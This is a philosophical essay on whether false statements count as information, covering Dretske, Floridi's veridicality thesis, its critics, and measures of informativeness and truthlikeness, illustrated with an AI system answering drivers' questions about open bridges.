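Channel conditions are only part of a reply. They account for errors caused by a broken spring, but Suppes is mainly concerned with errors whose causes nobody can identify, and which persist when we hold constant everything we know how to control. Dretske could say that a pressure gauge carries weaker information, such as that the pressure is within 5 units of the reading. That works if the gauge is never off by more than 5 units. In the usual theory of errors, however, very large errors are very improbable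 but possible, so no such range has a probability of 1.

Suppes seems right about how people use the word "information". But his examples don't answer Dretske's point about the bag of balls, because we still can't know that the ball is red. The disagreement is about whether all information must be able to give knowledge. Some accounts drop that condition and require only that a signal change a probability.

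### What kind of probability?

Loewer argued in 1983 that no existing theory of probability would meet Dretske's needs. Dretske mentions this in a footnote and replies, in effect, that he doesn't have to choose one. The probabilities could be long-run frequencies, physical tendencies or degrees of rational expectation, and the formulas would stay much the same. He prefers an objective reading because otherwise whether a person knows something would depend on who is judging, and one observer could truly say that she knows it while another truly says that she doesn't.

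More seems to depend on this choice than Dretske allows. With subjective probabilities, the definition no longer guarantees truth. The waiter in the first section gave one arrangement of the drinks a probability of 1 after a customer misremembered her order, and he was wrong. So Dretske must either use objective probabilities or add truth as a separate requirement. If the probabilities are frequencies, the problem of the Q meter returns, since someone has to decide which cases to count. The system's 85 per cent might be its record on these four bridges, on all bridges or on all the questions anyone has asked it.

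Cohen and Meskin try to define information without probability. On their account, a signal carries information about an event if the signal would not have occurred had the event not occurred. This definition doesn't refer to what anyone believes or knows. It keeps the truth requirement, because both the signal and the event must actually occur. On this account too, F cannot carry the information that A is open.

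*Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) argues that the proposal is worse than Dretske's theory because it fails to recognise genuine cases of information transmission. The bridges show how this might happen. A driver who knows that A and C are shut sees that D is shut too. On Dretske's definition, this gives her the information that B is open. But if B had not been open, A might have been open instead, and D would still have been shut. So on the counterfactual account, D's being shut doesn't carry the information that B is open, although the driver can work out that it is.

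### Speakers who don't know

If information depends on reliable connections, a speaker may be able to pass on information about something she doesn't know. Many philosophers have held that a hearer can't come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it. If they are right, and an AI system doesn't know anything, drivers can't get knowledge by taking its word, however reliable it is.

Graham (2000), in *Transferring Knowledge*, uses Dretske's theory to argue instead that a hearer comes to know that p from a statement only if her state of understanding the speaker as having asserted p carries the information that p. This condition doesn't mention what the speaker knows.

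Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, describe a creationist schoolteacher who has to teach evolution and learns a good deal about fossils to do so. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out what it shows, and tells the children that an extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, so he doesn't know it. But he would not easily have said it if it were false, and the children come to know it. Nobody before them knew about this particular creature, which is why Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, thinks that testimony can generate knowledge as well as transfer it. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that different people in the chain have different pieces of the knowledge. Even if Burge is right, the children learned something from a teacher who didn't know it.

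A speaker can also know something that a hearer can't learn from his statement. In the wine-taster case, which Graham adapts from Dretske, George always recognises a Médoc by its taste and knows that Médocs are Bordeaux. He can also recognise a Chianti, but he mistakenly thinks that Chianti is a Bordeaux. He drinks a Médoc at dinner and tells Michael that it was a Bordeaux. George knows this, but Michael can't learn it from him, because George would have said the same about a Chianti. At best, his statement carries the information that the wine was a Bordeaux or a Chianti.

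Graham also argues that a speaker's overall record is the wrong thing to look at. A boy who has often cried "Wolf!" for attention may see a real wolf and be so frightened that he would not have cried out this time without one. A stranger can then learn from him. If he sees a wolf but flips a coin to decide what to report, the stranger learns nothing, even if the report is true. Likewise, an AI system that is right 85 per cent of the time might read live sensors on some days and guess on others. On a day with live data, T might carry the information that B is open after all.

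Whether a hearer gains knowledge also depends on the other sources she might have believed. In Graham's newspaper case, the military orders every reporter in a country to write that the President is dead, whatever happens. One reporter, Andy, refuses, sees the assassination and reports it truthfully. Jenny happens to buy his paper, but would have believed any of the others just as readily. Graham thinks she doesn't come to know that the President is dead, because she would have been in the same state of mind if he had survived and she had bought a different paper. A driver with several AI systems on her phone could be in Jenny's position. Even if the one she opens is never wrong about bridges, she doesn't learn from it that B is open if she might as easily have opened and believed another that gives the same answer every day.

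## Floridi's arguments that false information is not information

Dretske's theory excludes lucky truths as well as falsehoods, while Floridi's excludes only falsehoods. When the messenger in Dretske's story writes "Herman" on the memo at random and happens to be right, the memo is information by Floridi's definition, although the employer can't learn from it who lost the draw. The argument from knowledge would therefore exclude something Floridi counts as information, and he relies mainly on two other arguments, one about how the adjective "false" works and one about how information can be lost.

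### The definition

Floridi (2003), in *From Data to Semantic Information*, starts from what he regards as the standard definition, on which information is meaningful data, and adds a requirement. On his revised definition, something is semantic information if and only if:

1. it consists of one or more data,
2. the data are well formed,
3. the well-formed data are meaningful, and
4. the meaningful data are truthful.

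A datum here is just a difference, such as that between ink and blank paper. Data are well formed if they follow the rules of some language or code. All five answers about the bridges meet the first three conditions. T, V and M also meet the fourth, but F and X don't, and Floridi calls such content "pseudo-information". A neutral account can leave out the fourth condition.

Lundgren explains that Floridi writes "truthful" rather than "true" because of things like maps. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, but calling it true sounds a little odd because it isn't a sentence. A flat map also misrepresents a round earth, so if maps can be truthful, truthfulness can't require being exactly correct in every respect.

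The second condition also has problems. Lundgren notes that people understand plenty of sentences with broken grammar. De Medeiros argues that data are well formed only relative to some set of conventions, so the definition presupposes meaningful conventions when it is supposed to explain how data become information. His example is the Voynich Manuscript, a book in an undeciphered script. Its symbols cluster and recur much as letters do in a real language, but nobody knows what rules they follow, if any. These worries are reasonable, but they apply equally to neutral accounts that use the first three conditions.

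*In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2007) limits its claim to factual content that can help someone come to know something. An order, an invitation or a chess move may be information in some other sense, and Floridi doesn't require those to be true. For the factual kind, he thinks "Mary is informed that Paris is the capital of France" is more like "Mary knows" than "Mary believes".

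English does seem to support him about the verb. It would be odd to say that a driver is informed that bridge A is open when it is shut. It is much less odd to say that she has false information about A, so the verb doesn't settle the matter for the noun. (Floridi opens his paper with a line from *Coriolanus*, "he did inform the truth", which if anything suggests that a messenger could also inform a falsehood.)

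### The splitting test

Floridi thinks that false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. In *How to account for information*, he also compares it to a false friend, who is not a friend. The word "false" does not always work this way, since a false proposition is still a proposition.

To support this, he borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Geach. A male policeman is male and is a policeman, so the phrase splits into two separate claims. "Good policeman" doesn't split in this way, because a man can be good at police work and a bad person. Floridi's argument is then:

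1. If false information were a genuine kind of information, the phrase "false information" would split.
2. It would then be correct to say that "The earth has two moons" is information about how many moons the earth has, and is also false.
3. That is not correct, because "The earth has two moons" is not information about how many moons the earth has.
4. Therefore, false information is not a genuine kind of information.

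Scarantino and Piccinini object that the third step begs the question, because it simply applies the truth requirement to one example, and Floridi gives no independent reason to accept it. Someone with a neutral account will say that the sentence is information and is false, so the phrase splits as easily as "false testimony" or "false impression". This objection seems decisive, because the test can only show what the person applying it already thinks about false information.

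The first step isn't true in general either. Good policemen are a genuine kind of policeman, although "good policeman" doesn't split. We can't infer that the man is good, but we can still infer that he is a policeman. Floridi needs the inference from "false information" to "information" to fail, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

Lundgren points out that even some of Floridi's own examples don't fit the pattern. If a fire alarm rings when there is no fire, it is a false alarm, but it is still correct to say that the alarm went off. Lundgren thinks that a counterfeit signature is also still a signature, since we couldn't blame someone for falsifying a signature if he hadn't provided one. A reviewer replied that only the owner of a name can sign it, and anyone else produces an imitation. But an impostor can sign a stranger's name without imitating anything, for example by making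 up a signature and also putting it on a fake identity card.

Lundgren then gives cases where people call something information before they know whether it is true. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other in court. On a veridical account, the jury has to decide which testimony is information. It seems more natural to say that the jury has information from both witnesses and has to decide which to believe. Similarly, people treat a forecast of three to five millimetres of rain as information today, but on a veridical account they have to wait until tomorrow to find out whether the forecast was information.

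Having to wait to find out whether a claim is true isn't a problem in itself. We can't tell which lottery tickets are winning tickets until the draw, but a winning ticket still has to win. Scarantino and Piccinini make a similar point against James Fetzer, who also rejects the truth requirement. Fetzer's example was "There is life elsewhere in the universe", which may be true even if nobody ever finds out. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that on a veridical account, the sentence is information if there is life elsewhere, whether or not anybody can tell.

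Lundgren's cases are better as evidence of how people use the word "information". People call a forecast information before the weather arrives, although nobody calls a ticket a winning ticket before the draw. A defender of Floridi's view could say that a forecast is always truthful as a report of what a weather model predicts. Lundgren replies that, by the same reasoning, "2 + 3 = 4" would be truthful as a report of what some confused person believes.

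If information must be exactly true, Newton's mechanics isn't information, because Einstein showed that it isn't exactly true. Floridi could reply that the theory is "truthful" because, like a flat map, it is close enough to the truth for most purposes. But then it would be information for an engineer building a bridge and not for an astronomer who needs the exact orbit of Mercury. Lundgren finds this confusing, and it seems simpler to say that both have the same slightly wrong information, and that the error matters only to the astronomer.

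### Losing information by changing what a text says

Floridi's other argument concerns the ways in which a text can lose information. In the version that Scarantino and Piccinini discuss, someone has a chemistry manuscript. If he burns it, the information is lost by physical means. If he shuffles all the letters, it is lost by syntactic means. Now suppose he negates every true sentence, so that the manuscript reads "Gold's atomic number is not 79" and "Water is not H₂O". The information seems to be lost again, this time by semantic means. We can put the argument like this:

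1. Negating every truth in the manuscript destroys information.
2. If false statements were information, the negated manuscript would contain as much information as the original.
3. In that case, negating the truths would not have destroyed any information.
4. Therefore, false statements are not information.

Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "loss of information" has at least three senses. The total amount of information can fall, the manuscript can lose the particular information it contained, or its information can become less useful to someone who wants to know about chemistry. On a neutral account, the negated manuscript may contain as much information as before, but it has still lost information in the other two senses. So the third step doesn't follow from the second.

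They support this with another manuscript, in which someone replaces every truth about chemistry with a truth about biology that carries the same amount of information. A chemist who relied on the manuscript has lost a great deal, even though it still contains as much information as before and every sentence is true. Floridi can't explain this loss by saying that falsehoods aren't information. Since people can lose information without any change in its amount or truth, a neutral account can describe the negated manuscript without difficulty.

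The second step is also doubtful. Scarantino and Piccinini follow Floridi in assuming that a true statement and its negation carry the same amount of information. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, that holds only when each has a probability of 1/2. T ("B is open") has a cont of 0.75, while its negation has a cont of 0.25. "Gold's atomic number is not 79" likewise leaves open every other atomic number. Negating specific truths would therefore remove most of the manuscript's content, even on a neutral account.

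Negating a vague truth, by contrast, increases the content. The negation of V ("A, B or C is open") is "D is open", which is false and has three times as much content as V. To keep the amount of content constant, we would have to replace each truth with an equally specific falsehood, as when someone changes T to F.

Negation is also easier to reverse than burning. A reader who knows that someone has negated every sentence can recover the original by negating each one again. The negated manuscript mainly harms readers who trust it.

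### The argument from four principles

Floridi's 2007 paper gives a longer version of the argument. It uses H for the informative content of an item and assumes four principles, which Floridi describes as "uncontroversial and fairly standard assumptions":

- P1: No item of information has negative content, so H(x) ≥ 0.
- P2: The content of two different items of information together is the sum of their separate contents, H(x) + H(y).
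- P3: A statement with a probability of 1 has no content.
- P4: A statement with no content is not information.

Floridi begins by supposing that every statement is information. He then excludes tautologies, which have a probability of 1, using P3 and P4. He also excludes contradictions, because they would otherwise be the most informative statements. This leaves contingent statements, both true and false, which he thinks most of his opponents have in mind.

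P1 and P2 imply, however, that adding another contingent statement to a database would always increase its content, even if half the statements contradicted the other half. Floridi finds this absurd. Someone who hears that a bridge is open and then that it isn't, and can't tell which message to trust, is left with nothing useful. So Floridi requires the database to be consistent.

Floridi also wants to exclude consistent falsehoods. He imagines that the last manuscript of an ancient work correctly states that Sextus Empiricus died in AD 201, when Simplicius went to Rome. A copyist instead writes that Sextus was alive in 201, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. The new text is consistent, so nothing in the argument so far implies that it has lost any content. Floridi thinks it has lost some, and concludes that only contingent truths are information.

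P2 is false as stated, because neither cont nor inf is additive for every pair of different sentences. Two books that share several chapters, for example, don't contain twice the information of one. Floridi put a further condition on the two items in his 2003 paper, but in 2007 he required only that they be different.

Lundgren credits Sven Ove Hansson with showing how serious this problem is. Suppose there are three items, x, y and z. By P2, x and y together have the value H(x) + H(y), and y and z together have the value H(y) + H(z). These two combinations are different, so P2 gives their total as H(x) + 2H(y) + H(z). But the combinations contain only x, y and z, which together have the value H(x) + H(y) + H(z). H(y) must therefore be zero, so by P4, y isn't information.

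Enomoto (2023), in *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis, "Semantic Argument"*, raises a problem that remains even if we accept all four principles. Enomoto concluded in the first version of this preprint that Floridi's defence of the truth requirement had failed, but in a later version reconstructed the argument more sympathetically and asked what its last step would need to work.

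Suppose a database contains three truths, each worth 2 units of content, and a copyist replaces one of them with a falsehood. If truth adds to the content of a statement, the falsehood might be worth only 1 unit, so the total would fall from 6 to 5. But the two remaining truths are worth 4 units, so the falsehood still adds content to the database, and none of the principles excludes this.

A falsehood could lower the total below 4 only if its content were negative. P1 rules out negative content only for items of information, so Floridi could say that falsehoods have negative content because they aren't information. But at this stage he is still treating them as information and trying to show that they aren't. If P1 applies to every statement, as Enomoto thinks intuition and academic tradition suggest, the argument supports only a neutral account with a consistency requirement, in which information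 is a consistent set of contingent statements, each of which may be true or false.

Floridi could instead assign every falsehood a content of exactly zero, and P4 would then exclude it. But he would need to argue for this separately, and de Medeiros points out that Floridi's own formula for informativeness gives positive scores to false statements.

Hilmi Demir, whom Enomoto discusses, doubts that there is any loss. Replacing "The coin landed heads" with "The coin landed tails" leaves the amount of content the same, whichever is true. Enomoto replies that Floridi can avoid this objection if truth counts towards content. But Enomoto admits that the principles are then no longer the standard and uncontroversial ones Floridi said they were.

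The idea of negative content makes some sense. A driver who believes F is worse off than one who has heard nothing, so a score for her progress towards the truth could reasonably be negative. But that score would measure F's effect on her beliefs, and it could be negative whether or not we called F information.

### How scientists use the word

Scarantino and Piccinini's main reason for a neutral account is that cognitive scientists and computer scientists already use one. They quote a 2002 study which found that older adults were more likely than young adults to believe "false information". If false information isn't information, the usual view that cognition involves processing information is incomplete, because brains, like computers, also process misinformation, which is a different kind of thing. Scarantino and Piccinini think it is uncharitable and unnecessary to attribute this mistake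 to whole fields of science.

Floridi may not have to attribute any mistake to cognitive scientists. He can say that when they write "information", they mean what he calls semantic content, and that everything they say about it is correct. This would be a little awkward, but scientists and philosophers often use the same word differently.

Scarantino and Piccinini add an argument from instructions. "Buckle up" is an instruction, and it is neither true nor false. In a computer, the same string of digits can serve as data at one time and as an instruction at another. They find it hard to see why false data shouldn't be information if instructions and true data both are. This argument seems weaker, because Floridi requires truth only of factual content. A requirement can sensibly apply to reports without applying to commands, just as we expect a witness's answers to be true but not the lawyer's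 questions.

Other early critics argued that falsehoods can be useful. According to de Medeiros, Fetzer thought that false scientific theories, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, could be productive, and that excluding them made the concept of information poorer. Floridi cites Dodig-Crnkovic for the similar view that false statements can suggest new ideas or describe what might have been the case.

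Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson defended Floridi against both critics in 2007. According to Scarantino and Piccinini, he replied that "information" covers many different things and no theory can fit every use of the word, so the fact that some uses don't fit Floridi's theory is no objection to it. De Medeiros adds that Sequoiah-Grayson thought the critics had misread the theory's scope, because Floridi designed it for a particular purpose.

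This is a good reply to anyone who merely lists counterexamples from ordinary speech. Scarantino and Piccinini respond that they are instead claiming that a theory of the role of information in cognitive science and computer science can't require information to be true. They accept that there are several kinds of information, and they don't object to a truth requirement in a theory that aims to explain knowledge.

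Sequoiah-Grayson's defence is also hard to reconcile with how Floridi describes his own project. Floridi's 2007 paper reviews "basic principles and requirements for any theory of semantic information", a broader aim than describing one useful concept among several. He can defend the truth requirement as part of a theory with a limited purpose or impose it on all theories of semantic information, but the point about many uses supports only the first option. Adriaans (2010), in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information*, observes that the theory is more or less independent of the standard notions of information in physics and computer science.

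### A sentence that is information only if it isn't

On a veridical account, Lundgren's sentence "This is not semantic information" is information if and only if it isn't, while on a neutral account it is false information. Lundgren considers several ways defenders of the truth requirement could avoid this paradox. Floridi doesn't count tautologies as information, so he might exclude the sentence as some kind of logical truth. But we could write "The sentence at the end of this paragraph is not semantic information" and put it at the end of its own paragraph. That sentence is hardly a logical truth, since it refers to itself only because of where it is placed.

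A more natural reply is that the sentence is meaningless, but people understand it easily. "This sentence consists of seven words" also refers to itself, and it is plainly meaningful, though false. Lundgren also has a second sentence for anyone who gives this reply: "This sentence is either not information and meaningful, or else it is not meaningful."

- If the second sentence is meaningless, what comes after "or else" is true, so the whole sentence is true although it means nothing.
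- If it is meaningful and true, it is information on a veridical account, but then both alternatives are false.
- If it is meaningful and false, both alternatives are false, so it must be information, although on a veridical account nothing false is.

A defender can be consistent only by accepting that a sentence can be true and have no meaning. Floridi's definition makes this difficult, because it tests data for truth only if they are already meaningful.

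A defender could also follow the logician Alfred Tarski, who dealt with the paradox of "This sentence is false" by requiring that any talk about the truth of a language's sentences take place in a separate language. If we treat "information" the same way, nobody can state the truth requirement in the language it is about. But Tarski designed his solution for formal languages, and Floridi's concept is supposed to apply to ordinary speech.

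Excluding self-reference may not solve the problem. Lundgren describes an endless list of sentences, each of which states that none of the later ones is information. If any sentence on the list is true, none of the later ones is information. But then each later one is also true, which makes it information. No sentence on the list seems to refer to itself, although philosophers disagree about whether such lists avoid self-reference.

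These replies all have drawbacks, but the paradox seems a fairly weak reason to give up the truth requirement. "Nobody knows that this sentence is true" causes similar trouble for knowledge. If it is false, somebody knows that it is true, which is impossible, so it must be true. But we have just proved that it is true, so we seem to know it, which would make it false. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people can know falsehoods. Concepts that require truth tend to produce such paradoxes, and we keep those concepts that are useful enough. Still, a neutral account is simpler in this respect.

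### How much of the dispute is verbal

In Søe's view, both sides accept that semantic content can be true or false, but they disagree about whether to call all of it information. She separates the two senses of the word, and she also tests her view by replacing "information" in each side's claim with that side's own definition. Floridi is then claiming that well-formed, meaningful and truthful data require truth, and his opponents are claiming that representational content doesn't require truth. Both claims are trivially correct, and they don't conflict.

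Søe attributes the different definitions to their authors' different aims. Floridi wants information to replace justification in the analysis of knowledge, so that believing a piece of information is enough to know it. Fetzer and Fallis want to define disinformation as a kind of information, so they need a concept that includes falsehoods. Scarantino and Piccinini want to describe what cognitive scientists study. Søe recommends a neutral definition, partly because a true statement can also mislead.

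Even if we set aside the word "information", it is unclear whether Floridi's concept serves his purpose. The memo with "Herman" on it is well formed, meaningful and true, but an employer who believes it still doesn't know that Herman lost. So on Floridi's definition, believing information isn't enough for knowledge, and he needs a further condition, perhaps about where the information came from.

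Floridi and De Medeiros also disagree about why false representations are useful. Floridi holds that when one helps someone, the information lies in a true part that we can extract from it or associate with it. De Medeiros objects that the ideal gas model, which physicists use to predict how gases behave, has no such part. It is false of every actual gas, and we can't divide it into true and false parts.

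This seems too quick. De Medeiros himself says that a physicist would describe such a model as giving information that is correct within a certain margin of error. We can then extract a truth from the model, that the pressure of the gas lies within that margin of the model's prediction. Floridi can call that truth the information and leave out the rest.

Extracting the true part works less well for explaining what people believe and do. Lundgren cites a 2016 study by Emily Thorson, which found that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes even after it had been effectively discredited. F correctly implies that bridges C and D are shut, but that true part doesn't explain why a driver who believes F goes to A instead of B.

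## Scoring answers by their closeness to the truth

Floridi thinks that false statements are not information, but that some are worse than others. If there are nine people in a library, "There are ten people in the library" is a much better estimate than "There are fifty", though both are false. Among true statements, "There is someone in the library" is much less informative than "There are nine or ten people in the library". In his 2004 paper, Floridi concludes that a falsehood that is nearly right may be more useful than a very vague truth, and he proposes a formula for how informative each statement is.

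### Floridi's formula

His model has three objects, a, b and c, and two properties, G and H. The objects might be figures on a page, with G meaning "four-sided" and H meaning "right-angled". This gives six elementary claims, such as "a is G", and 64 possible states, as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census. Suppose all six claims are true in the actual state.

The formula depends on the distance, θ, between a statement and the actual state. Floridi calculates it in one way for false statements and in another for true ones. A false statement's distance is its inaccuracy:

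θ = −(number of wrong claims ÷ number of claims)

A true but vague statement's distance is its vacuity:

θ = number of states the statement fits ÷ number of possible states

A complete and correct description has a distance of 0, a tautology has a distance of 1 and a contradiction has a distance of −1. The informativeness of a statement, ι, is then

ι = 1 − θ²

The minus sign puts falsehoods and vague truths on opposite sides of zero, and disappears when we square the distance.

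A message that makes all six claims, one of them false, has a distance of −1/6, so it scores 1 − 1/36 = 0.972. With three false claims it scores 0.75, and with six it scores 0. The true message "a is G, a is H, and at least one of the other four claims is true" fits 15 of the 64 states and scores 0.945. The true message "At least one of the six claims is true" fits 63 states and scores 0.031.

So the message with one error scores higher than both of these truths, although Floridi counts only the truths as information. This is consistent because he distinguishes being informative from being information. De Medeiros thinks this distinction is unstable. It also makes the word "information" of little use, since anyone offered the message with one error or the truth that fits 63 states would be better off with the message, which Floridi doesn't count as information.

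The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false statement "There will be 201 people" is more informative, in any natural sense, than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 people". Floridi's formula doesn't give this result as it stands. If we count "There will be 201 people" as one elementary claim, that claim is wrong, so the statement scores zero, the same as "There will be 5,000 people". We would also need to measure how far 201 is from 200.

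The squaring is also odd, because Floridi says that the first steps away from the truth should lower the score the most, as they do in the analysis of experimental error. Under his formula, the first wrong claim lowers it by 0.028 and the sixth by 0.306. He also defines a *quantity* of information, based on the area under the curve of ι, which does fall fastest at first. A truth that fits 15 states has 0.655 of the maximum quantity, and one that fits 63 has 0.0004. However, he works this out only for truths and leaves the quantity of misinformation for later work.

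D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, raises two further problems. First, there is no clear way to count the errors in a false statement unless it is a plain list of claims joined by "and". Floridi's classes cover 14 types of statement, whereas 64 states allow for 2⁶⁴ different statements, or about 18 quintillion. Second, the scores for truths and falsehoods don't seem to be on the same scale. Suppose that p, q, r and s are all true. The false statement "p and q are true, but r and s are false" and the true statement "p and q are both true, or q and r are, or r and s are" both score 0.75, though D'Alfonso thinks the true one yields more information.

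### Contradictions still score above zero

Floridi designed his theory to avoid the paradox that a contradiction gets the highest content score. Coghill's *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) shows that the formula fails to do this. In the contradiction "a is G and a is not G", one of the two claims is wrong, so its distance is −1/2 and it scores 0.75. Any contradictory list of elementary claims must include some claim and its negation, one of which is right, so its distance can never reach −1. But a consistent message that is wrong on all six claims has a distance of −1 and scores zero.

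Longer contradictions can score even higher. If someone makes all six claims correctly and then adds "a is not G", only one claim in seven is wrong and the formula gives 0.980, which is more than the consistent message with one error in six gets.

Floridi sets the distance of a contradiction at −1, but as de Medeiros notes, this value is stipulated and doesn't follow from the formula. Stipulating a value is an acceptable way to handle a special case, but it would work just as well for Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content measure. So the stipulation alone removes the paradox in Floridi's theory, and the truth requirement and the measurement of distance from the truth make no difference.

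Some contradictions may also deserve a score above zero. According to Coghill, D'Alfonso finds it intuitive that an inconsistent message should score higher if more of its parts are true. This seems reasonable for a database with a thousand correct entries and one that contradicts one of them, since most people who consult it will get a correct answer.

Coghill's replacement treats truth and falsehood as two axes at right angles instead of two ends of one line. He calculates a statement's distance along each axis, mainly from the number of states in which it is true or false, and subtracts the squares of the two distances from 1. Contradictions and tautologies both score zero. But every statement also gets the same score as its negation. T ("B is open") and "B is not open" both get the maximum score of 1, although a driver who believes B is not open has ruled out the only bridge she can cross.

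Coghill defends this result with a puzzle about two doors, one hiding a million dollars and the other death. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. If you know which guard is which, you can find the right door by asking either of them. That is correct, but you can learn from the liar only because you know he is lying. Coghill's measure therefore suits a hearer who already knows whether each statement is true, and most people who ask for directions don't know that.

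### Truthlikeness

Philosophers of science had been working on a similar problem since Karl Popper took it up in 1963. Popper thought science progresses by replacing false theories with ones closer to the truth, even if those are also false. A statement's truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is its closeness to the whole truth on a question. It depends on how much the statement claims and how much of that is right.

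Popper defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it implies more truths and fewer falsehoods. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose two theories, Old and New, are both false, and New implies some truth t that Old doesn't. Since New is false, it also implies some falsehood f. It therefore implies "t and f", a falsehood that Old doesn't imply. So New can't add a truth without adding a falsehood. A similar argument shows that it can't drop a falsehood without losing a truth.

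Later accounts measure distances between states instead of counting consequences. Frické (1997), in *Information using likeness measures*, proposed measuring the information in a theory by its distance from the perfect theory, or from the right answer to the question that led someone to seek the information. He uses no probabilities, and he allows false theories to contain information. A false statement can even contain more information than its true negation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness, "There are nine planets" is false because there are eight, but it is arguably closer to the whole truth than its negation, "The number of planets is either less than or greater than nine".

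D'Alfonso also measures information by truthlikeness. He endorses the truth requirement, but he writes that false statements give less information the more falsity they contain, which suggests that they give some. So, like Floridi, he has the problem of what to call a false statement that scores well.

The measures D'Alfonso examines include one that Tichý proposed and Graham Oddie developed. The distance between two states is the share of elementary claims on which they differ. A statement's distance from the truth is the average distance between the actual state and each state the statement allows, and its truthlikeness is 1 minus that average. D'Alfonso's example is a weather forecast with three elementary claims: it will be hot, rainy and windy. Suppose all three are true. "It will be hot" allows four states. One is the actual state, two differ from it on one claim in three, and one differs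 on two. The average distance is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 1/3, so the forecast's truthlikeness is 0.67.

Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, compares Floridi's formula with several alternatives on a case of this size. One is truthlikeness, calculated from the nearest and farthest states that a statement allows. Weighting the two equally gives the same scores as Tichý and Oddie for all the forecasts below. Another is partial truth, which is 1 minus the distance of the farthest state.

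| Forecast | Floridi's formula | Truthlikeness | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot and rainy | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Hot | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Hot, rainy and not windy | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hot, not rainy and not windy | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Windy or not windy | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Not hot | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Not hot, not rainy and not windy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

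Cevolani objects that Floridi's formula gives zero to every list of claims that are all wrong. "Not hot" gets one question wrong and leaves the other two open, while the last forecast gets all three wrong. Both score zero on Floridi's formula, but they differ in truthlikeness.

The tautology "Windy or not windy" gets a truthlikeness of 0.50. As a measure of information this looks like a mistake, since nearly everyone agrees that a tautology carries none, and D'Alfonso suggests setting its score to zero by stipulation. But we would then lose the baseline that 0.50 can serve as. A tautology amounts to giving no answer, and Cevolani observes that suspending judgment is better than accepting a strong falsehood. Any answer that scores below 0.50 would leave a hearer who believed it worse off than if they had heard nothing.

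Suppose the hall in the caterer's case holds 400 people, so no estimate can be wrong by more than 200. "201 people" is wrong by 1, which gives it a truthlikeness of 0.995. "Between 100 and 200 people" allows errors from 0 to 100, or 50 on average, so it scores 0.75. No answer scores 0.50, and "350 people" scores 0.25. This ranking seems right, because the caterer could work well with an estimate of 201 but would probably prefer no estimate to one of 350.

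Nearness matters less for the bridges, because a driver can't cross a closed bridge, however close it is to the open one. If we give B a distance of 0 and each closed bridge a distance of 1, T scores 1, V ("A, B or C is open") scores 0.33, no answer scores 0.25, and F ("A is open") scores 0. X ("A is open and A is not open") allows no states, so it has no average distance and its score must again be stipulated. M, the true statement about the staffed toll booth, scores the same as no answer, even if the driver goes to A because of it. These measures score a statement's content, whereas truth gain compares the probabilities a hearer gives to the true state before and after an answer.

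Cevolani prefers to explain Floridi's idea that information "encapsulates truth" in terms of partial truth rather than truthlikeness. He rejects the simplest reading, that only true statements are informative, because Floridi's own formula gives positive scores to many false statements. He instead counts a statement as informative if it conveys some truth about the subject. He reaches the same conclusion in a later paper, *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About the Truth* (2014).

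Partial truth captures one thing we might mean by the information in a false statement, but it never falls when a forecaster adds errors. In the table, "Hot" has a partial truth of 0.33. If the forecaster adds "not rainy and not windy", both of which are wrong, the partial truth is still 0.33, while truthlikeness falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Partial truth may be enough for someone who wants to know how much truth a forecast contains, but truthlikeness is the better measure for deciding whether to publish it.

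Cevolani takes no side on whether information must be true. He recommends analysing truth and information as independent concepts and then defining notions such as truthlikeness in terms of both.

### Which claims are elementary?

All these scores depend on how we divide the facts into elementary claims, and David Miller showed how serious this can be. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. We can describe any weather by whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan just as well as by whether it is hot, rainy and windy.

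Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicts that it will be rainy and windy but not hot. Another predicts that it will be none of the three. In the ordinary vocabulary, the first forecast contains one mistake and scores 0.67, while the second contains three and scores 0.

In the new vocabulary, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. A cool, rainy and windy day would be none of these. A cool, dry and calm day wouldn't be hot, but it would be both Minnesotan and Arizonan. So the forecaster who got rain and wind right now makes three mistakes, and the other makes one. The scores have swapped, although neither forecaster has changed her prediction. Floridi's formula has the same problem, since it counts mistakes in the same way.

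"Rainy" is surely a more natural property than "Minnesotan" for people who care about staying dry, but that isn't a fact of logic. Someone brought up on the new vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither", and call our word artificial.

The same problem arises with the bridges, without any invented words. If F makes the single claim that A is open, Floridi's formula gives it 0. But the driver knows that only one bridge is open, so to her F means that A is open and B, C and D are shut. Two of those four claims are wrong, so the formula gives F 0.75. V is true and fits three of the four states, so it scores 0.44. F therefore scores either much worse or much better than V, depending on how we write out F. The averaging measure is more stable here. Comparing states claim by claim changes its scores to 0.67 for V, 0.63 for no answer and 0.50 for F, but T still comes first,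 followed by V, no answer and F.

Frické's suggestion of measuring distance from the right answer to a question helps with this objection, because the question determines which claims matter. Coghill mentions an example of Floridi's in which a man phones a garage and says that his wife left the car lights on overnight, and now the battery is flat. In fact he left them on himself. His answer is completely right if the question is what is wrong with the car, but wrong if the question is who was careless. We can judge this without finding the one correct list of elementary facts about the car.

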